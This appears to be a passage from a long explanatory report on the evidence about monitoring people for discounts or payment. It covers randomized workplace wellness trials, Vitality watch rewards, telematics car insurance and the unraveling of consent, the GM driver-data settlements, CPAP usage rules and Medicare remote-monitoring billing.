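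*Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health, Health Beliefs* (Reif, Chan and colleagues, 2020) later found no significant differences between the groups in clinicians' measurements of weight, blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar after two years. Insurance claims showed no difference in diagnoses of diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol, or in visits to doctors and hospitals. The blood pressure result is precise enough to rule out an average fall of more than about 1.5 points in the upper reading. The figures for emergency visits are much less precise and don't rule out a meaningful drop.

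More people in the treatment group did say they had a primary care doctor (92%, compared with 86% in the control group). They also rated their own risk of obesity, high cholesterol, high blood pressure and high blood sugar slightly lower, although their measurements were no better. Asking staff how healthy they felt would therefore have misled an employer about whether the program worked.

### How healthy joiners look like savings

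A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who joins a program rather than from what the program does. The Illinois trial is unusual because it lets us compare the selection effect with the program's effect in the same workforce. The table shows differences in average monthly medical spending. The standard error indicates how much each figure might vary by chance, and chance could easily explain a difference smaller than about twice its standard error.

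| Comparison | Difference per month | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Joiners and non-joiners, before the program | −$115 | $52 |
| Joiners and non-joiners, first year | −$137 | $69 |
| The same, adjusted for known differences | −$104 | $62 |
| Effect of joining, from the randomized groups | +$18 | $79 |
| The same, adjusted for known differences | +$52 | $59 |

Here a joiner is someone in the treatment group who completed the screening and questionnaire. To get the randomized estimate, Jones and colleagues compared the whole treatment group with the whole control group, then attributed the difference to the joiners. This avoids comparing joiners with coworkers who chose not to join.

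Before iThrive existed, the people who later joined it already cost $1,384 a year less than those who didn't. If the university had run the program without a control group, a consultant could have credited it with the full difference between the two groups afterward, which was $137 a month, or about $1,648 a year. Since the program cost $271 per participant, the apparent return would have been about six dollars for every dollar spent, even though most of the difference predated the program.

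Adjusting for other information about the employees would not have fixed the consultant's estimate. Jones and colleagues had detailed data on pay, age, health and earlier spending, but adjusting for it shrank the gap by only about a quarter, to −$104, which is still outside the 99% confidence interval of the adjusted randomized estimate. Joiners must have differed from non-joiners in ways the data didn't capture, perhaps in how much they cared about their health.

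The people who joined were less likely than non-joiners to have very high medical bills, but also less likely to have none, so they weren't simply the healthiest. They were more likely to have run in the local races and less likely to be in the lowest-paid quarter of the workforce. Insurers that offer drivers a discount for being tracked face a similar problem, since careful drivers have more reason to accept.

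The same selection can save an employer money. Jones and colleagues calculated that if iThrive helped the university raise the share of its staff who resembled the joiners by 4.3 percentage points, the lower medical bills would cover the program's whole cost, even if nobody got healthier. The university would employ more people who were cheap to insure, and others would bear the cost of insuring people with higher medical bills.

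The Illinois trial found no sign of this. The program had no detectable effect on who stayed, and the data rule out an improvement in retention of 4.3 points or more. The trial couldn't test whether such a program attracts healthier applicants. Still, the calculation gives an employer a financial reason to buy a program that does nothing for health, and that reason fits neither Dworkin's definition of paternalism nor any ordinary idea of care.

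### The trial at 160 worksites

One university might be unusual, and a trial that randomizes individuals might miss how colleagues influence each other. Song and Baicker (2019), in *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes*, avoided the second problem by randomizing whole workplaces. They worked with BJ's Wholesale Club, an American warehouse retailer with mostly middle- and lower-income staff. Dietitians taught eight modules on subjects such as nutrition, exercise and stress at 20 worksites with 4,037 employees, while another 140 sites with 28,937 employees got no program. Firms that choose to offer a program may already have more health-conscious staff, as Baicker explained in Harvard Medical School's *Do Wellness Programs Work*, and randomizing sites avoided this bias too.

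After 18 months, 69.8% of the employees surveyed at the program sites said they exercised regularly, compared with 61.9% at the control sites. Similarly, 69.2% said they were actively managing their weight, compared with 54.7% at the control sites. But the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the ten clinical measures, the 38 measures of medical spending and use, or the three measures of employment, which included absenteeism.

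The self-reported gains may be real but too small or too recent to affect anyone's weight or cholesterol. They may also reflect what people had learned to say, since a person who has just taken a course on exercise knows which answer sounds good. Fewer than half of the employees took part in the surveys and screenings, so those who did may not represent the rest. The gym records in Illinois make it a little more plausible that people were repeating what they had learned to say.

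The follow-up lasted three years and compared 25 program sites with 135 others. According to MedCity News' *In another blow to workplace wellness programs, study finds no improvement*, employees at the program sites still reported better habits, but their health outcomes, spending and absence still did not differ significantly from those at the other sites. About 28% of employees at the program sites completed at least one module, and some received gift cards worth $25 to $50. Low participation could explain part of the result, though in Illinois twice that share completed the first stage without any clear benefit.

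Song and Baicker didn't conclude that employers should drop these programs. SHRM's *Study Stokes Fresh Scrutiny of Wellness Programs' Value* quotes them as saying that a program may be worth paying for if employees value it, but that the evidence is "underwhelming" if the aim is to save money or improve chronic conditions. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, also points to more focused efforts, such as a British program in which people with early type 2 diabetes changed their diets drastically with regular help from a nurse or dietitian. After two years, 53 participants had a sustained remission. That program was much more intensive than a class on healthy eating, and its participants were already ill.

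### Rewards that do change behavior

Paying people for a specific action works better than offering them a general program, at least while the payments continue. Hafner and colleagues describe a randomized trial of 105 patients with heart disease. Each week the treatment group started with $14 and lost $2 for every day they missed their step target. They walked about 1,000 steps a day more than the control group, and a difference remained eight weeks after the payments stopped. In a trial of 281 overweight employees, an equivalent reward and a lottery did not increase how often people reached 7,000 steps a day. A similar threat of losing money did, but the gain disappeared once the payments ended.

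Vitality's watch scheme applied the same principle on a much larger scale. Hafner and colleagues studied 422,643 members in the UK, the US and South Africa, of whom 91,000 took up the watch offer. They compared each person's exercise before and after getting the watch, using members who had only the weekly rewards as a reference group. Getting the watch was associated with a 34% increase in days of tracked exercise, or 4.8 extra days a month. Among members who were obese and inactive, exercise at least doubled in every country, but the US base was so low that doubling meant only 1.8 extra days. These members were less likely to take up the offer.

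Comparing people with themselves is better than comparing joiners with non-joiners because it removes fixed differences, such as a lifelong love of running. It can't fully remove changes in motivation, since someone who resolves to get fit may order the watch that same week and would have exercised more anyway. The study also left out people who had quit the Vitality program. Another possible problem is that a watch records walks that a phone left on a desk would miss. Hafner and colleagues tried to address this by separately analyzing people who already tracked their heart rate and people whose gyms had recorded their visits, but acknowledged that the first check was imperfect. Discovery commissioned the study and supplied the data.

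*The Vitality Active Rewards with Apple Watch Benefit* (Romanelli, Parkinson and colleagues, 2023) followed British members until September 2022. A first watch was associated with a 40% rise in active days, which seemed to last after the payments ended. A second watch was associated with a 13% rise and a third with an 11% rise. This study was also observational, so the same doubts about motivation apply.

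These results don't contradict the Illinois trial. Vitality paid for steps and measured exercise, while the Illinois researchers rewarded screenings and classes and measured health and spending. An incentive can get people walking without reducing their medical bills within two years. That may be a disappointing investment for an insurer, but a member who enjoys the walks still benefits.

### When a reward becomes a penalty

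The Affordable Care Act of 2010 raised the limit on rewards tied to health results from 20% to 30% of the cost of an employee's health coverage, and to 50% for programs to reduce smoking. Jones and colleagues note that an average family plan cost $18,764 in 2017, and 30% of that is $5,629. The limit applies equally to discounts and surcharges, which makes sense because an employer can turn one into the other by changing the advertised price.

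A better way to identify a penalty is to ask what people would pay if the program didn't exist. Suppose 100 employees each pay $2,000 a year for insurance. Their employer offers a $500 discount for joining a wellness program, and 60 of them join. If medical spending doesn't fall, the employer can recover the $30,000 in discounts by raising everyone's contribution by $300. Joiners would then pay $1,800 and the others $2,300. The employer advertised only a reward, but the 40 employees who didn't join would be funding the joiners' $200 savings by paying $300 more than before.

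Employees who stayed out of the Illinois wellness program were sicker on average and more likely to be among the lowest paid. If an employer funded the rewards through premiums, money would tend to move from those workers to healthier colleagues. This didn't happen in Illinois because outside funders paid for the rewards.

American courts have approached the question by asking whether participation is voluntary. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking staff for medical information that isn't related to their jobs, but makes an exception for voluntary health programs. In 2016 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, decided that a program could still be voluntary if it offered incentives of up to 30% of the cost of individual health coverage. AARP, which represents older Americans, sued. In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the commission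 had not adequately explained why workers had a free choice with that much money at stake, and the limit lapsed at the start of 2019. In January 2021 the commission proposed limiting many programs to trivial gifts, but the government withdrew the proposal within weeks.

In 2018, West Virginia's public employees resisted a wellness program in their state insurance plan. The plan wanted them to use Go365, a Humana app that awards points for exercise and other healthy behavior, and would have charged those who didn't take part $25 more a month. Teachers objected to the charge and to the tracking. The state backed down, but the app had already become one of the grievances behind a strike that closed schools in every county. The charge was small compared with the federal limit. Besides the amount, people seem to have cared at least as much about having to pay extra to keep their daily movements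 private.

More recent lawsuits concern tobacco surcharges, which many employers add to the premiums of staff who smoke. Federal rules require employers to offer another way to avoid the charge, such as a course on quitting, and to give the full reward to anyone who completes it. In a wave of class actions since 2024, employees have argued that their employers stopped the surcharge once they completed the alternative but didn't refund what they had already paid that year, or failed to explain the alternative properly. An employer that mainly wants people to quit loses little by refunding those who take the course, but one that relies on the surcharge for income has a reason to keep the alternative obscure.

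### Whether incentives are fair

Supporters of incentives point out that many people want to exercise or stop smoking but keep putting it off. The benefit is years away and the discomfort is immediate, so a small reward today can help them do what they already want to do. Kevin Volpp and colleagues argued in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2011 that employers often waste money by hiding a reward in a monthly premium, where people barely notice it, and that frequent, separate payments would work better. If this is right, small payments could achieve more than large ones and would put less pressure on people who can't afford to refuse.

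Harald Schmidt, Kristin Voigt and Daniel Wikler had raised the main ethical objection in the same journal a year earlier, which is that people don't have an equal chance of earning the reward. An office worker with a gym nearby can meet a weight target more easily than a cleaner with two jobs and a bad back, so a reward for results may go to those who needed the least help. The cleaner, already in worse health, may then also pay more for insurance.

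Both arguments can be correct, because they concern different designs. Paying people to take part, or to improve on their own starting point, avoids much of the unfairness of a fixed target, though not all of it, since even taking part requires time. The randomized evidence also weakens a common defense of large premium differences, that they lower costs for everybody. If general wellness programs save little or nothing, the people who pay higher premiums get little or nothing in return.

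Dworkin mentions a subtler worry that people may do the right thing for the wrong reason, as when parents pay a child to read. The child may come to enjoy reading, as a walker may come to enjoy walking. But a person who walks only for the points may stop when the points end, as the employees in the 13-week step trial did.

### AI coaches paid for by employers and insurers

An AI health coach sends people advice and reminders based on data such as their steps, meals or blood sugar. Omada Health, which sells programs for chronic conditions to American employers and insurers, added an AI nutrition assistant in 2025. Medicare may become a large customer too, since it proposed in its November 2026 roadmap to pay for AI lifestyle coaching based on results.

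The clinical evidence is encouraging but limited. Nestoras Mathioudakis and colleagues at Johns Hopkins reported in 2025 that adults with prediabetes did about as well in a prevention program led by AI as in one led by human coaches. The trial was randomized, so its evidence is much stronger than that from the uncontrolled 24-week pilot PHTI cited. But it had no group without coaching and wasn't designed to show whether an employer would save money. Its participants were also at high risk of a particular disease, and a structured program is more likely to help such people than a whole workforce.

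The wellness trials suggest that an AI coach offered to all employees will appear to save a lot of money even if it saves none. People who open a coaching app every day are probably healthier or more motivated than those who delete it, so comparing the two groups would repeat the error in the Illinois table. A coach may do more than iThrive did, because it can contact someone every day at very little cost and adjust its advice as it learns. The trials tested classes and screenings, so they can't rule this out, but they suggest that more contact, more recorded exercise and happier users would not be enough to show better health.

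Payment terms would influence which people the coach serves well. If an employer pays for each active user, the seller earns most easily from people who already like exercise and has little reason to try to reach someone who is depressed, in pain or working nights. Paying for good results can have the same effect if it rewards the seller for users whose blood pressure was already normal. Paying for improvement from each user's starting point is better, but some people with unusually high readings will improve without any help.

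Whether a coach's suggestion is advice or control also depends on the contract. A coach that suggests a walk is nudging, and the user can ignore it. If the employer uses the coach's records to set premiums, ignoring the same suggestion can cost her money, however friendly the wording. The user ought to know whether that is the case and who saves money if she follows the suggestion. Telling her this need not make the advice less effective. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default choice worked just as well when people learned that someone had chosen it to influence them.

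An employer can test whether a coaching app works with a simpler study than the one in Illinois. It could offer the app to a random half of its staff in January and to the rest a year later, then compare the two halves' medical spending, including that of employees who never opened the app. A seller whose fee depended on that comparison would gain nothing by recruiting only healthy employees.

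## Data given for a discount: evidence from telematics insurance

Wellness programs tend to attract people who would have cost their insurer less anyway. Car insurers that track their customers' driving face the same selection effect, but they can measure it better because they record how people drive and then see who makes a claim. They also state explicitly that customers get a lower price in exchange for their data, a trade that health monitoring programs often leave vague.

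### From the brake pedal to the premium

Telematics insurance is car insurance whose price depends partly on how the customer drives. A sensor in a plug-in device, a phone or the car itself records distance, speed, hard braking, late-night trips and sometimes location. Software combines these records into a score, usually with a formula the insurer keeps secret.

American car insurers typically multiply a base rate by factors for the driver's age, car, neighborhood and past accidents, among others, then add a charge for overheads and profit. The telematics score is one more factor. In the program studied in *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021), monitored drivers got an average discount of about 7% when they renewed, or about $27 on the average six-month liability premium of $380.

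*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) describes a more generous program at another large American insurer. A device stayed in the car for up to 26 weeks and beeped whenever the driver braked hard. Drivers got an average of 5% off for signing up and then a lasting discount that averaged 12% and could reach 25%. Drivers with a bad score could lose the discount, but the score never raised their premium.

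The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied could charge more for a bad score, but it rarely did. Drivers who got a surcharge or no discount were more sensitive to price than unmonitored customers, so raising their premiums risked losing them to a rival.

An insurer can use driving data in three ways. It can sort customers by risk, which lets it charge safe drivers less and keep more of them. It can change how people drive, because they know their driving is being scored. It can also put the data to secondary use, meaning a purpose other than the one it was collected for, such as selling it to another company. Only a change in driving prevents accidents. Sorting mostly changes who pays for them, and a sale may not benefit the driver at all.

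### Who volunteers, and who drives better

Jin and Vasserman had data on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. The insurer invited new customers to plug in a device during their first six months, and in most periods 10–20% completed the program. Because monitoring stopped after the program, the researchers could compare the same people's claims with and without the device. They used unmonitored customers to account for general trends.

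Participants made 23% fewer claims in the monitored period than they did afterward. The device was active for only 142 days on average, and scaling the effect up to a full six months gives a fall in risk of about 30%. Jin and Vasserman knew about participants' past accidents and traffic violations but couldn't track their claims from one period to the next before they joined, so the comparison shows only that claims were lower with the device in the car and rose after it was removed. By then the insurer had set the discount, so the drivers had less reason to be careful. Jin and Vasserman also looked for signs that participants had permanently learned to drive more safely, but found no clear evidence.

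The change in driving accounted for 64% of the gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers in the first period. The rest came from selection, because safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, even among people who looked the same on the insurer's other measures. The scores also predicted later claims. In the six months after monitoring ended, drivers with the best scores had about 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while those with the worst scores had about 40% more.

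In *Discussion of "Buying Data from Consumers"*, Collard-Wexler (2019) asked which effects reported in an earlier draft would last and how to interpret the 27% of participants who dropped out. Nearly all of them left during a two-month grace period, when the insurer was showing people the discount they could expect, so Jin and Vasserman count them as having refused monitoring. When they included everyone who had started, the estimated effect on driving was larger, so the dropouts don't seem to explain it. A more serious limitation is that everyone in the program had volunteered. People who refused may have been less able to change how they drove, so an insurer that made monitoring compulsory shouldn't expect a 30% improvement.

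Soleymanian and colleagues studied how monitored customers drove. Of 135,540 people who asked for a quote between 2012 and 2014, about 30% chose monitoring. They were younger than the others, averaging 39 rather than 49, probably because young drivers pay high premiums and have little driving history to show that they are safe. After six months they braked hard 21% less often. They improved more in states with higher premiums, which suggests that they were responding to the money as well as to the device's beeps.

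However, they didn't drive any less. Learning to brake gently takes little effort, but most people can't move closer to work. Similarly, a nurse on night shifts couldn't easily avoid a penalty for late driving. Even the braking measure can diverge from safety, because the device also beeps when a driver rightly brakes hard for a child who runs into the road.

Jin and Vasserman also estimated the program's value, using a model of how drivers choose between insurers. Compared with having no monitoring, the average driver gained $11.60 a year and the insurer gained $7.90, while its rivals lost $6.20 because they had fewer safe customers. The net gain was $13.30, but it fell to $4.80 when the researchers removed the improvement in driving from the model, so sorting drivers by risk accounted for only a small gain.

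### How refusing becomes a bad sign

These estimates assume that monitoring did not raise prices for people who refused it, though in theory it could. Suppose an insurer can't tell three drivers apart, but Ann's claims will cost $400 a year on average, Ben's $600 and Carla's $800. If the insurer only needs to break even, it charges each of them $600. Then it offers monitoring that reveals each driver's true cost.

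Ann joins, and her premium falls to $400. Ben and Carla now cost $700 on average, so their premium rises to $700. Ben had nothing to gain from monitoring when he was paying $600, but now he can save $100 by joining. Once he does, only Carla is left, and she pays $800 whether she joins or not. The insurer can infer her risk from her refusal without ever having tracked her.

Economists call this unraveling, and Paul Milgrom set out the logic in 1981. It is a serious problem for any defense of monitoring based on consent, because each driver in the example was free to refuse, but by the end refusing no longer protected anyone.

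Jin and Vasserman found no unraveling, for several reasons. The average driver needed a gain of $93 to accept monitoring. An insurer also has no reason to pass on everything it saves. If it passed on half, Ann would save $100, just about enough for her to accept monitoring, but Ben would save only $50 and stay out. A rival with many untracked customers could also offer Ben something close to his old price. In the researchers' simulations, the most profitable surcharge for unmonitored drivers was only 2.7%. The real insurer charged none, mainly because some state regulators disliked any price increase.

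None of these limits is permanent. Until the second half of 2016, no other insurer offered monitoring in the three states that the researchers used for their model. If most insurers tracked most drivers, Ben would have fewer alternatives. The $93 might also shrink once the sensor is built into the car and drivers can share its data with one tap.

### Who gets to keep the data

The insurer kept its scores private, so a safe driver couldn't easily use a good score to get a better price elsewhere. This let the insurer give a driver who turned out to be 30% safer than expected a discount much smaller than 30%. Jin and Vasserman simulated a seemingly obvious remedy, a data-portability rule that would make the scores available to competing insurers. The table compares the simulated rule with the insurer's actual pricing and with the most profitable pricing it could have chosen while keeping the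 data private. Dollar figures are per driver per year.

| Pricing | Sign-up discount | Share of market monitored | Consumers' gain over actual pricing | Total gain over actual pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, data private | 4.6% | 3.0% | – | – |
| Most profitable, data private | 22.1% | 4.4% | $4.70 | $8.40 |
| Most profitable, data shared | 8.3% | 3.4% | $2.20 | $2.90 |

An insurer that can keep its data private has reason to pay drivers well for it, because it can earn the money back later. If rivals can use the scores to attract its safest customers, the insurer pays less at the start and fewer drivers sign up. Sharing the data therefore cuts consumers' gain from $4.70 to $2.20, even though rivals compete harder for monitored drivers.

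Jin and Vasserman's conclusion that the rule would lower consumer welfare holds only in comparison with a pricing strategy that the insurer never used. Consumers in the simulation are still slightly better off than they were in reality. This doesn't show that the rule helps them, because the last row reflects a change in the insurer's pricing strategy as well as in its control of the data. The researchers suggest a compromise similar to a patent, in which the insurer keeps the data for a limited time before sharing it.

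The argument applies only partly to medicine. A company that supplies blood-pressure monitors may also invest less if competitors can use its readings. But a patient's readings matter for treatment as well as price, and a new doctor may need them on the first day.

### When drivers didn't know

Unlike the drivers in these studies, many General Motors customers apparently did not know they were making a trade. GM launched Smart Driver in 2015 and promoted it as a way to drive more safely. It recorded hard braking, speeding, seat belt use and the times of trips, according to *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data* (Constantin, 2026). The states that later sued alleged that GM sold this data to Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which turned it into reports and ratings that some insurers used to set prices.

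The alleged failures of consent began at the dealership, where most customers enrolled while buying a car. Smalley (2026) reports in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* that staff got bonuses for signing people up and that GM ranked dealerships by enrollment. GM also told more than 370,000 enrolled drivers that they weren't enrolled. It later removed them without telling them about the mistake, and the brokers and insurers kept the data it had already sold them.

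The attorneys general said nearly 10.3 million drivers were affected, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. They also alleged that GM earned a little over $20 million from the sales. If both figures cover the same people, GM got about $2 per driver. A driver whose premium rose by $100 because of the data would have lost fifty times as much. Secondary use of data can earn the seller very little and still be expensive for the driver, which is one reason not to trust a company's own judgment of what is worth selling.

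The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint against General Motors (GM) and a proposed settlement in January 2025, and finalized the order a year later. For five years, GM may not give location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals for insurers and lenders. For 20 years, it must also get customers' consent before it collects, uses or discloses certain data from their cars, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026). The FTC objected to the hidden sale of data but not to drivers trading their data for a discount. It told people who commented on the order that drivers can still send data straight to their own insurer for that purpose.

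In October 2026 GM agreed to pay $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia, without admitting wrongdoing. California had already reached its own settlement, with $12.75 million in penalties, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office. These settlements restrict GM as a seller of data but place few limits on buyers. Michigan's insurance department, for example, told Michigan Public that insurers there may use data from third parties.

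Texas sued the carmaker GM in 2024, and Smalley reports that the case was still under way in late October 2026. In January 2025, the state also sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity, which analyzes driving. According to Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025), Texas alleges that the companies hid tracking software in phone apps, gathered location data on more than 45 million people, and used it to justify higher premiums or refuse coverage. The complaint names Life360, an app that families use to see where their relatives are, so anyone who installed it to keep an eye on a frail parent could have been supplying data to a car insurer.

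No court has settled whether those allegations are true. In April 2025 a Texas judge ruled that the state's courts had no jurisdiction over Allstate's parent company or the subsidiary Arity 875 (Bloomberg Law, *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow*, 2025). Texas appealed, and the appeal judges seemed divided at a hearing about Arity 875 in May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court*, 2026). The dispute so far concerns where Texas can sue, so it has not clarified for drivers what an insurer may collect.

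Health data can take similar routes. Some consumer health apps have shared it with advertisers, and a medical device can send it directly to whoever pays the bill.

### A breathing machine that reports its own use

People with obstructive sleep apnea repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep because their airway closes. The usual treatment is a CPAP machine, which holds the airway open by blowing air through a mask. Most modern machines record when the patient uses them and send the data through a built-in modem.

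Under Medicare's long-standing rule, a new patient gets a CPAP machine for a 12-week trial. For Medicare to keep paying, the machine's records must show at least four hours of use on 70% of nights in some 30-day stretch of the first three months. A clinician must also confirm that the patient's symptoms have improved. Many private insurers apply a similar test. The test has a sensible purpose, since an unused machine doesn't help the patient, and patients tend to overestimate how much they use theirs.

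The cutoff can still give odd results. One patient wears the mask for exactly four hours on 21 nights out of 30 and leaves it off on the other nine, which comes to 84 hours. Another wears it for three and a half hours every night, or 105 hours. If they keep this up for the whole trial, only the first meets the usage rule, even though the second gets 25% more treatment.

Clinics could use the same records to help patients without threatening them. If the records show that someone takes the mask off after an hour each night, the clinic can call and ask why. If the mask leaks, a better one would help the patient more than a deadline would.

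Consent can be weak here too. The paperwork may well mention that the machine transmits data, but people who have just learned that they stop breathing at night are unlikely to read it closely.

### Why illness is not like braking

A driver who refuses monitoring usually keeps the insurance at the old price, but a CPAP patient who refuses may have to pay for the machine or go without treatment. Jin and Vasserman's $93 estimate of the average driver's dislike of monitoring is therefore a poor guide to how much patients dislike it. Someone who badly needs a machine might accept tracking that she would pay hundreds of dollars to avoid, so a high acceptance rate would be weak evidence that patients don't mind being tracked.

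Illness is also harder to control than braking. Carla might drive more carefully to escape her $800 premium, but she couldn't get rid of multiple sclerosis to escape a higher one. Some people can't sleep in a mask because they panic or have insomnia, and a discount won't change that. This affects the economics as well as the fairness, because nearly two-thirds of the gain in the car study came from better driving. If a health insurer collects data on something patients can't change, that part of the gain disappears, and what remains is mostly a lower bill for healthy people and a higher one for the sick.

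Sorting customers by risk can do some good in medicine if the insurer uses it to offer help. A sudden drop in someone's daily steps might prompt a call from a nurse, whereas a car insurer can do little about a bad driver except charge more. The same data could lead to a phone call or a surcharge, depending on what the insurer is allowed to do with it and which is more profitable.

Since 2014, American law has barred insurers from charging ill people more for individual and small-group health policies. Life insurers have much more freedom. In 2018 John Hancock, an American life insurer, announced that it would include the Vitality program in all its life policies. Customers who chose to share data from a watch or phone could earn up to 15% off their premiums.

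Life insurance is in some ways a better fit for such a program than health insurance, because the insurer and the customer both want the customer to live a long time. But a step count reflects illness as well as effort. A woman with worsening arthritis walks less because it hurts, and an insurer that set prices by steps would treat her like someone who had stopped trying. Her premium could rise as she became frail, although people buy long-term policies when young largely to protect themselves against that kind of bad luck.

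Unraveling may also be more likely with watches than with cars. Many people already wear one, so sharing the data takes no extra effort, and those with the best figures have good reason to share. An insurer could then start to treat a refusal to share as a sign of poor health. There is no study of wearables comparable to Jin and Vasserman's, so this is a prediction, and strong competition from insurers that don't ask for data could prove it wrong.

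### What European law forbids

The European Union has set firmer limits on the secondary use of health data. The European Health Data Space, a regulation that came into force in March 2025, will let researchers, companies and public bodies apply to use health data for purposes such as research and public health. Most of these rules will apply from March 2029. The data can include medical records, insurance claims, and readings from medical devices and wellness apps. People will have a right to opt out.

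The regulation forbids anyone who gets data this way from using it to exclude people from insurance or change their premiums. It also forbids advertising based on the data. These bans apply whether or not the patient consents, which avoids the problem Ann, Ben and Carla had. If an insurer may not use the data to set prices, it can't penalize anyone for refusing to share it.

But the ban covers only data obtained through the new system. It doesn't stop a life insurer from offering customers a discount for sharing data from their watches, though general privacy law and national insurance rules still apply. Unraveling could still start this way, with the healthiest customers volunteering their data.

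## Remote monitoring paid by activity or by outcome

Medicare has long paid medical practices for remote patient monitoring only if the patient's home device sends readings on enough days and staff spend enough minutes on the case. Since July 2026, it has also paid some companies for much the same monitoring based on whether patients get healthier. Both arrangements can use the same blood-pressure cuff and software, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of how Medicare pays, although companies choose which arrangement to join.

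### Fees for days and minutes

Medicare splits monitoring into three billable components. A practice bills once for teaching the patient to use the device. Each month it can bill for supplying the device and for treatment management, in which staff review the readings, make treatment decisions and talk to the patient. Through 2025, the device fee required readings on at least 16 days out of 30, and the treatment fee required at least 20 minutes of staff time in the month. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *Telemedicine Services 2025 vs. 2026 National Payment Comparison* (2025) lists those fees as $43.02 and $47.87.

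Two new codes lowered the thresholds in January 2026. One covers 2 to 15 days of readings and the other covers the first 10 minutes of staff time, according to *Remote Physiologic Monitoring (RPM)*, a notice from Noridian, which processes Medicare claims. The code for fewer readings pays the same as the code for 16 days or more, about $48 according to CompuGroup Medical, a software vendor. VivoCare Solutions estimates in *Coding/Billing News & Announcements RPM* that the 10-minute code pays about $26. The table shows what a practice could bill for one patient in a month, excluding the set-up fee.

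| Readings and staff time | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day, 9 minutes | $0 | $0 |
| 2 days, 10 minutes | $0 | about $73 |
| 15 days, 19 minutes | $0 | about $73 |
| 16 days, 20 minutes | $90.89 | $99.20 |
| 30 days, 39 minutes | $90.89 | $99.20 |
| 30 days, 40 minutes | $129.38 | $140.62 |

In 2025 Medicare paid a practice $90.89 more when a patient reached a sixteenth day of readings and staff reached a twentieth minute of work, though neither the extra day nor the extra minute was likely to affect the patient's health. Suppose a woman with steady blood pressure had measured it on 14 days by the 27th of the month. A reminder program tuned to the practice's income would have kept reminding her until she reached 16 days and then stopped, whatever her readings were. Under the 2026 codes it could stop after two days. That is easier on her, but the practice now earns the same device fee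 for a patient it barely monitors as for one who measures every day. Chris LaDuke, a vice president at CompuGroup, called the equal payment "a window worth taking seriously" and expects Medicare to cut the rate for fewer readings once it has a year of claims.

Payment based on minutes can also affect which alerts are sent. In the earlier calculation of an alert threshold, a false alarm cost the operator 10 for a nurse's phone call. If that cost is $10 and the call raises a patient's monthly total from 18 minutes to 20, the practice earns about $26 more and makes a $16 profit on the false alarm. An operator that considered only the practice's accounts would send that alert whatever the patient's risk. If the patient's total were already 25 minutes, the same call would bring in no extra money, and the operator would have a reason to avoid it.

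Only staff time counts toward the treatment management fee, so a practice can lose money when AI saves time. If software cut the time a nurse spent on a patient from 20 minutes to 12, the practice would get about $26 for treatment management instead of $52. At $50 an hour, the nurse's saved time would be worth less than $7. The practice could make up the loss by enrolling more patients, which would also bring in more device fees.

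Patients normally owe 20% of these charges unless other insurance covers their share. For a month with 16 days of readings and 20 minutes of staff time, they owe $19.84. Someone whose blood pressure has been under control for a year might reasonably ask whether the monitoring is still worth paying for.

### Growth and gaps in the bills

Medicare payments for remote monitoring rose from $15 million in 2019, when the program began covering it widely, to $536 million in 2024. Nearly one million people received it in 2024, according to *Billing for Remote Patient Monitoring in Medicare* (2025), a report by the Inspector General of the US health department. The 2024 total was about 0.05% of Medicare spending, but it was 31% higher than the year before.

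HHS OIG's *Additional Oversight of Remote Patient Monitoring in Medicare Is Needed* (2024) covers the earlier part of this growth. Between 2019 and 2022, the number of patients rose from about 55,000 to 570,000. The average payment per patient doubled, from $266 to $545, partly because the average length of monitoring rose from less than three months to more than five. In 2022, a quarter of patients were monitored for over nine months. Some of them may have needed it that long, but Medicare sets no limit on how long monitoring can last, and a monthly fee gives a practice no financial reason to end it.

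About 43% of the patients in 2022 had no bill for at least one of the three components. About 28% had none for set-up and education, 23% had none for a device, and 12% had none for treatment management. The last figure is the most worrying, because some of those patients may have sent in readings that nobody used.

Some of the 43% may have received adequate care, since the Inspector General counted bills and Medicare doesn't require a practice to bill for everything. A patient who sent readings on 12 days every month would have had no device bill, even if a nurse had called her and adjusted her pills. The old threshold therefore produced some of the gap. *OIG Recommends Additional Oversight of Remote Monitoring Services*, from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, similarly argues that many of the issues come from how the codes work and may not be real problems.

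The 2025 report looked for practices with unusual billing. A typical practice that regularly billed for monitoring had about 70 monitored patients and added five a month. But 32 practices more than doubled their intake of new patients from one month to the next, an increase of at least 100 patients each. One billed for nearly 3,400 new patients in a single month. Another 45 practices had no earlier relationship with over 80% of the patients they monitored, although traditional Medicare requires one. At 52 practices, more than three-quarters of the patients never had a bill for treatment management, while at most practices this was true of fewer than 1%.

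HHS OIG did not review medical records and is clear that unusual bills don't prove fraud. A large clinic might, for example, launch a program and enroll hundreds of people at once. But there is certainly some fraud. In 2023, OIG warned about companies that cold-called Medicare patients, signed them up whether or not they needed monitoring, and then usually billed for monitoring that never happened. Medicare is poorly equipped to catch these companies, because its billing codes don't record what a device measures, and for about 44% of patients in 2022 it didn't know who had ordered the monitoring. One provider billed for 23,569 hours of treatment management in 2022, although a year has only 8,760 hours. That may have been legitimate, because a supervisor can bill for staff under a single number, and Medicare doesn't know how many staff there were.

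More encouragingly, the bills show that Black patients received monitoring at a higher rate than other groups, and that people with both Medicare and Medicaid received it at twice the rate of those with Medicare alone. Both groups have more chronic illness. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied underestimated Black patients' needs because they had generated fewer bills in the past, whereas a fee for each monitored patient gives both practices and cold-callers a reason to enroll anyone who qualifies.

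### Where monitoring improves health

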